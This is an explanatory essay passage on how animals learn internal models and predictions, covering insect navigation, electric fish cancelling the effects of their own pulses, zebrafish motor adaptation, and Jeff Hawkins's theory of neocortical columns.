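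Matteo Mischiati, Anthony Leonardo and their colleagues therefore measured the head and body separately. According to the University of Maryland's *Alumnus Matteo Mischiati is lead author of sensorimotor control study in Nature*, dragonflies typically refuse to hunt in artificial conditions, so the team built an indoor arena with natural scenery and lighting as bright as a sunny day. They stuck reflective markers on the dragonflies and filmed them chasing fruit flies or a bead on a wire. HHMI, the medical institute that employed the team, reports that the dragonflies made large, orderly turns while the prey flew straight, which a missile-like rule would not predict. They were lining up their bodies with the prey's flight path so as to arrive underneath it.

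During these turns, the dragonfly's head rotated against its body, which kept the prey's image from sweeping across the eye. Mischiati, Lin and colleagues report in *Active head control and its role in steering during dragonfly interception flights* that the prey typically drifted 13° relative to the body but only 5° relative to the head. The largest disturbance came from the dragonfly's own wingbeats, which rock its body, and the head countered the rocking with practically no delay. A dragonfly takes about 25 milliseconds to move its head in response to a drifting image, so vision was too slow to drive these corrections.

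The remaining possibilities, according to the same abstract, are that the mechanism is "predictive or proprioceptive". Proprioception is the sense of the body's own position and movement. Webb notes that a sensory loop in some insects can respond within about a millisecond. A fast reflex from the neck might therefore be mistaken for prediction. In a later paper in *Nature*, the team favoured forward and inverse models of the dragonfly's body together with a model of the prey's motion. The turns the dragonfly made while its prey flew straight are good evidence that it does more than react to the prey, but they are weaker evidence for a forward model, since an inherited rule such as "get under the prey and face the way it is going" would also produce them.

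*Heuristic Rules Underlying Dragonfly Prey Selection and Interception* (Lin and Leonardo, 2017) describes a simpler prediction that dragonflies make before take-off. Of 105 take-offs, 100 followed a quick head movement that put the prey near the sharpest part of the eye. The dragonfly then tracked the prey for about 300 milliseconds, ignored it if the combination of its apparent size and speed was not typical of catchable insects, and timed its launch to when the prey would pass directly overhead. For example, an insect flying at 1 metre per second, 40 centimetres away, crosses the dragonfly's view at about 140° per second, so if it is 28° short of the overhead point, it will get there in 0.2 seconds. The dragonfly can make this prediction from the prey's angle and angular speed, without a model of its own body.

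Dragonflies probably predict, but these experiments don't show that they learned to, because none of them altered the dragonfly's wings or neck and then looked for an aftereffect.

### How a fly learns which way it is facing

The best evidence that an insect learns a model comes from a ring of neurons in the fruit fly's central complex, a structure in the middle of the brain. *A computational model of the integration of landmarks and motion* describes the central complex as highly conserved across insects and notes that cockroaches have similar direction-sensitive cells there.

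*Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex* recounts how Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman discovered the ring's function. They held a fly's head still while the fly walked on a ball floating on air. The ball's rotation moved a pattern on the surrounding screen, so the fly could turn in a virtual scene. They used a microscope to record activity in neurons that divide the ring into 16 wedges. Five or six neighbouring wedges were active at any time, and this "bump" of activity moved around the ring like a compass needle as the fly turned.

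The bump persists in the dark. Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, found neurons that help move it. Some respond to clockwise turns and others to anticlockwise ones, and their connections push the bump one way or the other. In effect the circuit computes

new heading = old heading + turning speed × time

so a fly that faces 90° and turns at 120° per second for a quarter of a second should end up with its bump at 120°. This is path integration for direction alone. Whether it also counts as a forward model depends on where the turning signal comes from. Fisher, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Sensorimotor experience remaps visual input to a heading-direction network*, list visual motion, body sense and copies of motor commands as possible sources, and only the last would fit the strict definition.

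Small errors in turning speed add up, so the fly also needs landmarks. It can't inherit knowledge of them, because no genome could specify which tree will stand to the east of a particular fly. The anatomy suggests a solution. Each visual neuron responds to a certain part of the view, but extends around the entire ring and contacts every compass neuron. If all those contacts were equally strong, they would carry no information about direction.

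Fisher and colleagues recorded from 73 compass neurons in 68 flies while flashing a bright bar at random positions. The bar inhibited most neurons at some positions and not at others, which means that many of the possible connections were weak or silent. A neuron's place on the ring had no consistent relation to the part of the scene that inhibited it, so the same wedge might be active for quite different views in two flies. The flies had inherited the full set of contacts, but something other than inheritance had determined which ones were strong.

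To test whether experience did the selecting, the researchers let each fly explore a scene with one bar, then spent 20 minutes showing it a scene with two identical bars on opposite sides, so that half a turn brought back the same view as a full turn. The bump began to jump between two positions about 180° apart. When the second bar was removed, the old relation between scene and bump sometimes returned at once, but in about half of the 19 flies it kept flipping or settled at a new value. In recordings from single neurons, a neuron's response to the bar changed only if the neuron had been active at some headings and quiet at others during the training, so seeing the new scene was not enough by itself.

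Kim, Hermundstad and colleagues (2019), in *Generation of stable heading representations in diverse visual scenes*, used light to switch on compass neurons at a chosen point on the ring, which moved the bump there. They showed the fly a scene at a fixed angle to the bump, then rotated the two together in steps for five minutes. When the fly regained control of the scene, the bump kept the imposed angle to the scene. The same procedure had no such effect in darkness or in flies without the light-sensitive protein.

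In the learning rule that Kim and colleagues propose, the inhibitory connection between a visual neuron and a compass neuron weakens when both are active and strengthens when only the compass neuron is active. Suppose a tree is in front of the fly while the bump sits in wedge 4. The neurons that respond to the tree gradually stop inhibiting wedge 4 but keep inhibiting the other wedges. The next time the tree appears in front, the bump forms most easily in wedge 4, even if errors had moved it to wedge 6.

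This is close to the scheme in Wolpert's equation for the unseen hand, in which movement carries the estimate forward and sensation corrects it. Here the correction depends on a mapping that the fly has learned. Together, the two parts also let the fly generalise. Kim and colleagues trained some flies with the bump confined to half the ring, and in 6 of 10 the new relation held around the whole ring. When training covered only a sixth of the ring, it still did so in 7 of 20. When the fly turns beyond the trained region, the movement carries the bump to the appropriate place, and the fly can then link the new view to that position. If the fly had only memorised pairs of views and positions, the relation would not have extended beyond the trained region.

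The researchers could teach a fly a backward map, in which the scene moved the bump in the wrong direction. The circuit can learn this false map within minutes, so it clearly isn't just using an inherited one. In their simulation, continued turning eventually corrected the mistake, but the trials with real flies were too short to show whether they would recover.

The model covers only a single angle, and it probably works only as a local compass, because the circuit does not appear to correct for the fly's movement from place to place. Later work has concentrated on how flies use the compass. In a webinar described on World Wide's *Heading* page, the neuroscientist Ann Hermundstad explained how hardwired steering circuits can combine the heading signal with a goal signal that experience modifies. In 2024 Peter Mussells Pires and colleagues reported neurons that compare the two signals in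 walking flies, and they could make a fly set off in a chosen direction by stimulating the goal neurons. They and others had used wiring diagrams to find the relevant cells. The fly inherits the steering circuits but has to learn what the headings and goals refer to.

### Ants on stilts

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* wander in search of food and then run almost straight back to a nest entrance they can't see. To do so, an ant needs the direction and length of each stretch of its outward path:

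home vector = −(sum of all the steps, each with its direction)

Ants use the sky to find the direction home. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested how ants measure the distance. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel from the nest to a feeder and caught them there. The researchers lengthened some ants' legs with stilts of pig bristle, shortened others' to stumps, and put the ants in a parallel channel to walk home. Unaltered ants began searching for the nest after about 10.2 metres, those on stilts after about 15.3 and those on stumps after about 5.75. The ants evidently measured distance by their strides, since those with altered legs took roughly as many steps as on the way out, though the steps were now longer or shorter.

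When the same ants later made the whole trip on altered legs, they came home correctly. They did not need to learn a new stride length to do this, because an ant that counts 700 steps out and 700 steps back will arrive whatever the length of its steps, provided that it stays the same. A feedback controller copes with a motor on the head for the same reason, since neither method depends on the quantity that changed.

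The ant's home vector counts as an internal model. The ant computes a new vector on every trip, using a method it appears to have inherited.

### Do honeybees have a map?

Steinbeck et al. (2020) point out that many orientation behaviours, such as homing in ants and bees, also depend on cues that insects may have to learn. Researchers have long disputed whether a honeybee remembers a set of separate routes and views or has a cognitive map in Tolman's sense, in which all known places have positions relative to one another.

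Randolf Menzel's group in Berlin fitted bees with tiny transponders and tracked them by radar over fairly flat, open land. In experiments published in 2005, the group caught bees about to fly home from a feeder and released them elsewhere. The bees first flew the course that would have taken them home from the feeder, then searched in loops. After that, many flew straight to the hive from wherever they were, and some went by way of the feeder. A bee that knew only its feeder route should not have been able to choose between two destinations from an unexpected place.

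In 2014, James Cheeseman, Menzel and others tested whether bees might instead be using the sun to work out a course. They anaesthetised bees for six hours, which stopped the internal clock that bees use to allow for the time of day when reading direction from the sun. When the bees woke, they misjudged compass directions and, as expected, flew the first leg at the wrong angle, but they then got home about as well as untreated bees. The team concluded that the bees were relying on the layout of the land, and the title of their paper claimed proof of a cognitive map.

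Allen Cheung and a dozen colleagues replied the same year that the evidence was still not convincing. An anaesthetised bee loses track of time but still remembers what its surroundings look like. If it has stored views from near the hive, it can get home by flying so that the panorama matches them more and more closely, without knowing the position of anything. The Berlin group answered that the horizon at their site was too low and uniform to guide bees in this way. The dispute then depends on what a bee's low-resolution eyes can make out at several hundred metres, which is hard to establish from radar tracks.

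Webb set out an alternative in 2019, in *The internal maps of insects*. A bee that integrates its path knows its present position relative to the hive, and it can store that value whenever it finds food. Suppose feeder A is 300 metres east of the hive and feeder B is 400 metres north. The way from A to B is

B − A = (0, 400) − (300, 0) = (−300, 400)

or 300 metres west and 400 metres north, a direct flight of 500 metres that the bee has never made. Two stored vectors are enough for this shortcut. If the bee also links vectors to the views it has met, then a displaced bee that recognises a view can recover its position and do the same sum. There is no need for a single map on which every place appears.

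A large enough collection of remembered views, each with a vector attached, would contain the same information as a map, so the difference between them is partly a matter of definition. The two accounts make different predictions when a bee is in a place it has no memory of. A map would help there only if the bee could relate its new surroundings to known ones, for example by distant landmarks, while separate vectors would not help at all. This is hard to test because young bees make exploratory flights around the hive, and experimenters can rarely be certain which places a bee has never seen.

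In 2023 Zhengwei Wang, Menzel and colleagues tested bees that had never visited the food and had only followed the waggle dance, by which a returning forager indicates the direction and distance of food from the hive. The researchers caught the bees as they left the hive and released them somewhere else. The bees flew roughly the course the dance had indicated, which led to the wrong place from the release site, but their later searching leaned towards the food's real location. They had apparently learned from the dance where the food was, as well as which way and how far to fly. This is the strongest result so far for Menzel's side, though Webb's account may also explain it, since a bee that recognised its surroundings could recall the vector to the hive and add the vector from the dance.

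In both accounts, the bee has a learned spatial memory that it can recombine to reach places by new routes, so neither account reduces its navigation to a fixed routine. They differ on the format of that memory.

### Objects and plans

Navigation might be a special case, since natural selection has had a long time to shape it. Objects that bees never meet in nature are a harder test. In 2020 Cwyn Solvi and colleagues gave bumblebees a choice between cubes and spheres, with sugar water in one shape and a bitter liquid in the other. Some bees learned the difference in the light, with a clear cover that kept them from touching the shapes. In darkness, these bees then spent more time on the shape that had held sugar water. Bees that had learned by touch in the dark could pick out the right shape by sight alone.

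A link between a particular image and sugar can't explain this, because there was no image in the test. The bee must have stored something about the shape that both sight and touch can use. It may have stored only that one object has edges and the other does not. Because the experiment used only two shapes, it can't show whether the bee learned a model of a cube or a single feature of it.

Olli Loukola and colleagues reported in 2017 that bumblebees could learn to roll a small ball to a marked spot for sugar water. Untrained bees watched a trained one do this with the farthest of three balls, because the experimenters had glued down the nearer two. When the observers tried it with all the balls free, they mostly used the nearest one, even if it was a different colour from the ball they had seen move. They behaved as though they knew that a ball had to end up on the spot and that any ball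 would do, rather than copying the demonstrator's movements. A simpler possibility is that watching drew their attention to the balls and the target, and they learned the rest by trial and error.

*Portia* jumping spiders, which hunt other spiders, are a better example of planning because they choose a route before they move. In experiments that Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson published in 1997, a spider on a raised perch could see prey and two walkways, only one of which led to the prey. To reach either walkway, the spider had to climb down to where it couldn't see the prey, and sometimes had to walk away from the prey first. The spiders took the correct walkway more often than expected by chance, without any practice on the apparatus.

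*Portia* may choose its route by a fairly simple procedure. Before it sets off, it sweeps its narrow field of sharp vision along the walkways. Later work by Tarsitano and Richard Andrew suggested that it follows a continuous path with its gaze and turns back when it meets a gap. The spider would then have to remember only which walkway it looked at longest. The choice still depends on information that is no longer in view, so *Portia* is doing more than reacting, but it needn't imagine the journey.

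Fiona Cross and Jackson later used an expectancy-violation method. They let a spider see a certain number of prey, then changed the number while the spider was on its detour and couldn't see them. Spiders that found a different number were less likely to continue the hunt than those that found the scene unchanged. The prey were still suitable, so the spiders' hesitation must have depended on what they had seen earlier. Their expectation is a prediction about the world, although a spider that only noticed a mismatch with memory would act the same way.

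### Octopuses

An octopus has about half a billion neurons, far more than any insect, and most of them are in its arms. It learns well. In the 1950s Brian Boycott and J. Z. Young used mild electric shocks to teach octopuses not to attack a crab when it appeared with a white square. Octopuses without a vertical lobe, a structure at the top of the brain, had great trouble remembering this.

Tal Shomrat, Binyamin Hochner and colleagues studied this more closely in 2008. Connections in the vertical lobe strengthen after intense activity, as those in the mammalian hippocampus do. The researchers stimulated the lobe electrically to strengthen its connections in advance, which left little room for further change. These octopuses could still learn during a session to leave a red ball alone, but they remembered it poorly the next day. Cutting the lobe's input also impaired long-term memory. The lobe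 therefore seems to be where lasting memories form or at least begin. Its arrangement, in which a modest number of inputs fans out to millions of tiny neurons, resembles that of the insect mushroom body.

However, an octopus could remember what to avoid without having a model that predicts the results of its movements. The nearest thing to a sensorimotor test came in 2011, when Tamar Gutnick and colleagues built a transparent maze that an octopus could enter with only one arm. The arm had to pass through air, so it couldn't find the food by taste, and most of the octopuses learned to guide it by sight into the correct compartment. This shows that the octopus brain can use vision to control an arm, even though the arms have a great deal of independence. But the animal could watch its arm throughout, so it could have succeeded using ordinary feedback alone. If octopuses adapted to an altered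 view of the arm and kept compensating after the view returned to normal, that aftereffect would be better evidence of a model.

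## Do fish predict without a neocortex?

Fish have a pallium but no neocortex, and one group, the mormyrids, is probably the best-understood case of learned sensory prediction in any animal. These African fish sense their murky surroundings with electricity. An organ in the tail emits a short pulse a few times a second, and the fish detects nearby objects by how they distort the pulse's field. A separate set of receptors in the skin picks up the far weaker fields of its prey, such as worms and insects. The fish's own pulse swamps these receptors. Each pulse sets them ringing for 100 to 200 milliseconds, about as long as the usual gap before the next one (Enikolopov, Abbott and Sawtell, 2018, *Internally Generated Predictions Enhance Neural and Behavioral Detection of Sensory Stimuli*).

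A male cricket inhibits his hearing during each burst of his own song. Mormyrids do much the same in the pathway they use to detect other fish's pulses. If they did it in the pathway for prey, they could almost never sense worms, because the receptors there keep responding long after each pulse. In that pathway, they need to subtract the response to their own pulse and keep the rest.

### The negative image

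In 1981 Curtis Bell showed that they learn to do this. Fukutomi and Carlson (2020) describe his experiment in *A History of Corollary Discharge*. Bell paralysed the fish. This silenced the electric organ, but the brain kept sending the command to fire, and he could record it. He also recorded from neurons in the electrosensory lobe, the first part of the brain to receive signals from the skin.

At first the command alone had no effect on these neurons. Bell then delivered an artificial pulse after every command. The neurons responded strongly, but the response shrank within minutes. When he stopped the pulses, the command alone produced roughly the reverse of the neurons' first response to the pulse, lowering their firing rate at moments when the pulse had raised it. This "negative image" faded as more commands occurred without a pulse.

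Bell withheld an expected sensation and found a response whose shape and timing matched that sensation. Fatigue can't explain why the neurons stopped responding to the pulse. When Enikolopov and colleagues delivered the same pulse at times unrelated to the command, the neurons responded about as strongly as they had at the start.

The negative image depends on timing. When the brain commands a pulse, it sends a brief efference copy to the granule cells, a large population of small neurons. The ringing that the copy has to cancel lasts longer. In *A temporal basis for predicting the sensory consequences of motor commands*, Kennedy, Wayne and colleagues (2014) found that relay neurons spread the copy out, so different granule cells fire at different delays after the command. The granule cells connect to neurons in the lobe that also receive signals from the skin.

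These connections change by an anti-Hebbian rule. In Hebbian learning, a connection strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. In the electrosensory lobe, a connection weakens if the granule cell fires just before the receiving neuron produces a certain kind of spike, and otherwise it tends to strengthen. If the pulse excites a neuron 20 milliseconds after the command, the connections from granule cells that fire at that delay weaken, so the neuron receives less excitation at that moment. If the pulse suppresses the neuron at 60 milliseconds, the connections from granule cells active then strengthen. The connections stabilize once the neuron fires at a steady rate throughout.

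Take an imaginary neuron whose firing the pulse changes by +20 spikes per second at 20 milliseconds, −10 at 60 and +4 at 100. The granule cells' correction starts at zero, and after every 1,000 commands it changes by half of what is left to cancel:

new correction = old correction − 0.5 × (effect of pulse + old correction)

The table gives the part of the pulse's effect that remains, in spikes per second.

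| Commands so far | At 20 ms | At 60 ms | At 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +20 | −10 | +4 |
| 1,000 | +10 | −5 | +2 |
| 2,000 | +5 | −2.5 | +1 |
| 3,000 | +2.5 | −1.3 | +0.5 |
| 4,000 | +1.3 | −0.6 | +0.3 |

Suppose that a worm adds 3 spikes per second at 60 milliseconds. Before learning, the neuron would have fired at 7 below its resting rate, and the worm's effect would have been too small to notice among much larger swings. After 4,000 commands the rate is 2.4 above rest, and the worm stands out. The correction doesn't cancel the worm's signal, because that signal has no fixed delay after the command. If the pulse disappeared, the command alone would change the firing rate by about −19, +9 and −4, which is Bell's upside-down copy. Learning took 10 to 20 minutes in real neurons, or about 2,500 to 5,000 commands. The electric fish learns a whole sequence of expected sensations, rather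 than the single number that the animal with a motor on its head had to learn.

### How well the prediction works

Enikolopov and colleagues also tested whether cancellation helps the fish notice prey. A mormyrid briefly speeds up its commands when it detects something new, even if it is paralysed. The fish reacted less to a worm-like signal when artificial pulses began to follow the commands, but the reaction then recovered about as fast as the neurons came to cancel the pulses. The reaction did not recover when the pulses came at times unrelated to the commands.

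The researchers then injected a drug that stops the connections from weakening but not from strengthening. The neurons fired too much after each command, and the fish reacted less to the worm-like signal. This is weaker evidence, because the drug both prevented the negative image and added a disturbance of its own.

The lobe has more than one layer, so connections deep inside it must somehow change in ways that improve its final output, a problem that artificial networks also face. In *Continual Learning in a Multi-Layer Network of an Electric Fish*, Muller, Zadina and colleagues (2019) studied the intermediate neurons, which receive about 90% of the granule cells' connections and inhibit the output neurons. These intermediate neurons produce broad spikes about once a second, which drive learning, and narrow spikes about 50 times a second, which carry signals onwards. After more than an hour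 of pairing, the pulse had little effect on the broad spikes or the output neurons, but it still affected the narrow spikes. Muller and colleagues concluded that the narrow spikes carry the prediction that the output neurons need for cancellation. The intermediate neurons learn and produce output at the same time, in different parts of the cell, whereas artificial networks usually alternate between the two.

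A wiring map of the lobe, published in *Nature* in September 2026, helps explain how the fish can learn quickly without adapting to noise. *Electric Fish Keep From Blinding Themselves With These Brain Cells*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, says the map shows that cells with fast-changing connections are always paired with cells whose connections change slowly. The fast cells adapt quickly but are vulnerable to random variation, and the slow cells provide stability.

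The prediction is also more flexible than a single stored waveform. *Generalization of learned responses in the mormyrid electrosensory lobe* reports that negative images learned at low pulse rates carry over to high ones. In *An Internal Model of Sensorimotor Context in Freely Swimming Electric Fish*, Wallach and Sawtell recorded from unrestrained fish and found that the brain cancels the effects of movement on the active electric sense, even though these effects depend heavily on what is nearby. Their modelling and experiments indicate that the lobe combines motor signals with electrical feedback to make predictions that suit the surroundings.

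### The cerebellum as a predictor

The electrosensory lobe is wired much like the cerebellum, and related circuits occur in other animals. Fukutomi and Carlson describe one in skates that cancels electrical signals caused by the animal's own breathing, and another in scorpion fish that is involved in sensing water flow. Mice have one outside the neocortex, in the brainstem, at an early stage of hearing. When experimenters repeatedly played a sound as a mouse licked, neurons there came to respond less to it. Some of these circuits may rely on sensory feedback from the movement instead of an efference copy.

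The same review describes neurons in the monkey cerebellum that respond to unexpected head movements. When experimenters put a load on the monkeys' movements, so that the usual command no longer had the usual result, the neurons' responses changed gradually, in step with the monkeys' behaviour. This is close to a real version of the experiment with the motor.

*Prediction signals in the cerebellum* argues that the cerebellum makes and tests predictions about more than movement, including reward. The paper describes the tissue as strikingly uniform and asks how one kind of circuit could do so many jobs. Mountcastle's proposal raises the same question about the neocortex, so a uniform circuit with many uses may not be what distinguishes the neocortex.

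### Zebrafish in a virtual current

A week-old zebrafish larva is so small and transparent that a microscope can record neurons anywhere in its brain. When the scene around it drifts forwards, as if a current were carrying the fish back, it swims to hold its place. In *Brain-wide neuronal dynamics during motor adaptation in zebrafish*, Ahrens, Li and colleagues (2012) paralysed larvae, recorded their swimming commands from the motor nerves, and used the commands to move a striped pattern beneath them. They could then change the gain, which is how far the pattern moved for a given command.

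Lowering the gain effectively made the larvae weaker, and they compensated with stronger commands. Larvae swim in short bouts. The first bout after a change was the same at either gain, the second already differed, and the adjustment levelled off after about ten bouts. The researchers then showed the larvae a pattern that moved steadily for ten seconds regardless of how the larvae swam, and tested them at a medium gain. The first bouts still reflected the earlier gain, so the larvae had stored some information about it.

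Some neurons fired briefly after the gain fell, as neurons that signal prediction errors might. Many were in the cerebellum and the inferior olive, a brainstem structure that sends signals to the cerebellum. After the researchers damaged the inferior olive with a laser, six larvae still swam with the pattern but no longer adjusted significantly to the gain.

Markov, Petrucco and colleagues (2021), in *A cerebellar internal model calibrates a feedback controller involved in sensorimotor control*, found a simpler explanation for quick reactions to altered feedback. They varied the feedback from bout to bout so that larvae could not predict it. The tail beat did not change until about 220 milliseconds after each alteration began, which is long enough for the fish to react to what it sees. A simulated feedback controller, which adds up visual motion and triggers swimming when the total reaches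 a threshold, reproduced these reactions without an internal model. Larvae still reacted this way after the team destroyed their Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellum's outer layer.

The simulation alone does not explain the ten-second memory in the earlier experiment. Ahrens and colleagues had suggested that the memory could come from some neurons continuing to fire at a higher or lower rate, which would not require any change in connections.

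Markov and colleagues found better evidence for a model when they delayed the visual feedback by 225 milliseconds over 210 trials. The larvae at first swam in longer bouts, then gradually shortened them. When the delay ended, their bouts were shorter than before it began, as expected if they had learned a model. Larvae without working Purkinje cells did not significantly shorten their bouts during the delay, and the team concluded that the model depends on the cerebellum.

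The evidence that the larvae learned is stronger than the evidence that the learning took place in the cerebellum. In the experiment with damaged Purkinje cells, even the larvae with an intact cerebellum showed no significant aftereffect. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how much the trained larvae shortened their bouts.

### Prediction and place in the fish forebrain

Fish may also make predictions in the pallium. In *Zebrafish capable of generating future state prediction error show improved active avoidance* (2021), Torigoe, Islam and colleagues surrounded adult zebrafish with screens that responded to their tail beats. If the walls turned blue, a fish had ten seconds to swim forwards into a red area to avoid an electric shock. If the walls turned red, it had to stay where it was. Of 129 fish, 45 reached the learning criterion, and the researchers analysed recordings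 from 32 that reached it again in the next session.

Groups of neurons in the pallium came to respond to each colour according to what it meant for the fish. In a third of the fish, another group became active only when the scene differed from the favourable one that the fish was apparently predicting. These fish escaped more efficiently than the others, but this does not show that the neurons' activity caused the better escapes. The other fish also learned to escape, so the task does not require this activity.

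Torigoe and colleagues recorded mainly from a region that they consider a possible counterpart of the neocortex. If they are right, a supporter of Hawkins could argue that the fish were using a simpler version of the neocortical circuit. That argument doesn't work for the electric fish, whose predictions arise in a lobe that resembles the cerebellum.

The outer side of the fish pallium probably corresponds to the hippocampus, and goldfish need it for one kind of navigation. An intact goldfish can learn where a place lies relative to several landmarks and reach it from a new starting point. *Spatial Cognition in Teleost Fish* reports that damage to this region reduces performance nearly to chance and leaves goldfish unable to find the place from new starting points. Damage to other parts of the pallium has no such effect. *The role of learning and environmental geometry in landmark-based spatial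 reorientation of fish* reports that goldfish with damage to this region had trouble using the shape of a rectangular tank to find their bearings, but could still use distinctive features. Rats can also navigate in more than one way, by learning either a place or a turn.

Recordings support the idea that fish represent space in the forebrain. *Boundary vector cells in the goldfish central telencephalon encode spatial information* (Cohen, Vinepinsky and colleagues, 2023) reports neurons that fire less the farther the fish is from a boundary in a particular direction. These neurons are in the telencephalon, the front part of the brain, which includes the pallium. *A population code for spatial representation in the zebrafish telencephalon* (Yang, Mammen and colleagues, 2024) describes recordings from across the brains of freely swimming larvae. The telencephalon contained place cells, which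 are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

Place cells show that the fish brain holds information about where the fish is. This isn't enough to show that the brain has a forward model, which must also predict where the fish's next movement will take it.

### What experience changes in a toad

Toads and frogs also lack a neocortex, and they catch prey largely by an inherited rule. *The dual rod system of amphibians supports colour discrimination at the absolute visual threshold* quotes Jerome Lettvin and colleagues' observation that a frog will leap at any small moving object, including a dangled piece of meat. Jörg-Peter Ewert spent decades studying the brain circuit that controls this behaviour in toads. An intact toad strikes at small moving objects and avoids large ones. According to *Activation of the hypothalamic feeding centre upon visual prey detection*, toads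 with damage to the thalamus and pretectum, two regions that process visual signals, also strike at large objects. The circuit therefore seems to produce a strike unless these regions suppress it, and a toad could follow such a rule without predicting what its prey will do or what the strike will feel like.

Experience can still change the toad's response. *Temporal Profile of Brain Gene Expression After Prey Catching Conditioning in an Anuran Amphibian* describes a task in which food rewards change how fire-bellied toads snap at a visual target. Frogs can also become more cautious after a single encounter. In *Bombardiers and assassins*, 15 of 20 frogs attacked a bombardier beetle, which sprays irritating chemicals, when it was the first insect offered. Only 5 of 23 frogs attacked the beetle if they had first met an assassin bug, which can stab.

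The frogs may have generalised from one unpleasant insect to another. But five of the 23 had swallowed the bug, and all five then ignored the beetle, so a reduced appetite could explain part of the difference. Either way, experience changed which objects the frogs attacked, but the experiment gives no evidence that they learned to predict the sensory results of their own movements.

Fish combine inherited and learned behaviour in a similar way. *Experience, circuit dynamics, and forebrain recruitment in larval zebrafish prey capture* found that larvae with no experience of prey turned their eyes inwards and flicked their tails when they saw it, as hunting larvae do. Experienced larvae did so more often.

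### Old but narrow

Learned prediction is very probably older than the neocortex. Skates, bony fish and mammals all have cerebellum-like circuits that learn to cancel predictable input. Their common ancestor lived long before the first mammals and probably had such a circuit too. The mormyrids' electric sense is poor evidence for the age of the ability because it is a specialisation.

Each model researchers have demonstrated in fish has a narrow use. An electric fish predicts the electrical effects of its own behaviour, and a zebrafish larva adjusts to how its swimming moves the scene. Neither result shows that the fish can apply its model to an unrelated problem.

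Navigation gives the best evidence of broader learning, because a goldfish can use the same spatial memory from several starting points. Islam, Torigoe and colleagues (2024) report in *Adult zebrafish can learn Morris water maze-like tasks* that adult zebrafish can also learn to find a safe zone they cannot see. The fish had to find this zone to avoid something unpleasant, and the experiment did not test whether they could use what they learned for another purpose.

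A stronger test would let zebrafish explore a virtual tank without shocks or rewards, then make one area dangerous and block the usual way out. A fish with a reusable model should choose a good new route on its first attempt. If fish with a damaged pallium couldn't do this but could still adjust to a changed gain, that would also help distinguish flexible planning from the cerebellum's predictions about movement.

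## How does Hawkins's theory say the neocortex models the world?

An electric fish learns to predict the effects of its own pulse, but it can't apply that model to anything else. Jeff Hawkins thinks the neocortex avoids this limit by repeating one circuit that can learn a model of almost anything, whether a coffee cup or a branch of mathematics. His theory, which he has worked on for more than twenty years, began as an account of prediction. He later added the claim that now distinguishes it, that each small patch of neocortex tracks where its sensor is on whatever object the animal is exploring.

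### One circuit with many uses

In 1978 Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every region of the neocortex does fundamentally the same thing. He argued that the wiring inside each region is much the same, so whether a region handles sight, touch, movement or language depends mainly on which inputs reach it. Rao (2024), in *A sensory–motor theory of the neocortex*, cites an experiment that fits this idea. When researchers rerouted signals from the optic nerve to the auditory cortex, neurons there came to respond to visual patterns.

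If Mountcastle was right, anyone who works out what one column does will have explained most of the neocortex. He left open what the column's circuit computes. In *Have We Missed Half of What the Neocortex Does?*, a talk at MIT, Hawkins (2017) concluded from Mountcastle's idea that a column can't be a simple filter, since the same circuit has to account for language and engineering as well as touch. Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells*, use "column" as a convenient name for about a square millimetre of neocortex and don't claim that it has a physical boundary.

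Hawkins first proposed that the neocortex stores sequences of patterns and recalls them to predict what will come next. He called this the memory-prediction framework in *On Intelligence* (2004), which he wrote with the journalist Sandra Blakeslee. The book arranged the regions of the neocortex in a conventional hierarchy, with predictions travelling down it. In the MIT talk, he explained why he had started with prediction. He said he would notice even a slight dip in the lectern as he slid his hand along it, so he must have expected it to feel a certain way.

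### A neuron that predicts

In *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses*, Hawkins and Ahmad (2016) proposed how a single neuron could make a prediction. The main excitatory neurons of the neocortex each receive thousands of connections, most on branches, called dendrites, far from the cell body. By Hawkins's count, fewer than a tenth of the connections are close enough to make the cell fire. But when 8 to 20 neighbouring connections on a distant stretch of dendrite become active together, they trigger a local surge called a dendritic spike. This raises the cell's voltage, usually without making it fire.

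Hawkins and Ahmad interpret this raised voltage as a prediction that the neuron's main input is about to arrive. If the input comes, the primed neuron fires slightly before its neighbours and inhibits them.

The scheme depends on a handful of connections being able to recognise a pattern among a great many cells. Hawkins and Ahmad work out the odds for a population of 200,000 cells, of which 1% are active at any moment. Suppose a dendrite connects to ten of the 2,000 cells in the pattern it has to recognise. Any given cell has a 1 in 100 chance of being active in some unrelated pattern, so the chance that all ten are active is about

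(1/100)¹⁰ = 1 in 100 billion billion

A neuron with 6,000 connections could recognise about 300 patterns if it used 20 connections for each, to allow for noise. This assumes that the patterns are random. Similar patterns would share more cells, so the neuron would confuse them more often.

A network of these neurons can learn sequences, such as the tunes C–D–E–F and G–D–E–A. F follows E in one tune and A follows it in the other, so the network has to represent E differently depending on the first note. In the model, each note activates its own set of minicolumns, which are narrow stacks of cells that all respond to the same input. If the note is unexpected, every cell in those stacks fires, but if it is expected, only the cell primed by the earlier notes fires in each stack. The cells that fire for E after C–D therefore prime the cells for F, while those that fire for E after G–D prime the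 cells for A.

This works for a tune because its notes come in a fixed order, but a finger can move over a cup in any order, and no brain could memorise every possible sequence of touches.

### Where the finger is on the cup

Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui (2017), in *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning*, dealt with this by adding a location signal. They ask the reader to imagine reaching into a black box with one finger to identify the object inside. One touch is rarely enough, but after a few the reader would recognise a coffee cup and could predict what the finger would feel wherever it went next. They reasoned that the brain must represent the fingertip's location in the cup's own reference frame to make this prediction. Because each fingertip touches a different part of the cup, they concluded that each column needs its own location signal.

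A brain that predicts the feel of the handle before the finger reaches it must have some information about where the finger is going. But each column need not work this out locally, because one specialised region could track all ten fingers and send each column its result. The 2017 paper also didn't provide a full mechanism for producing the location signal, and its simulations supplied the location as an input.

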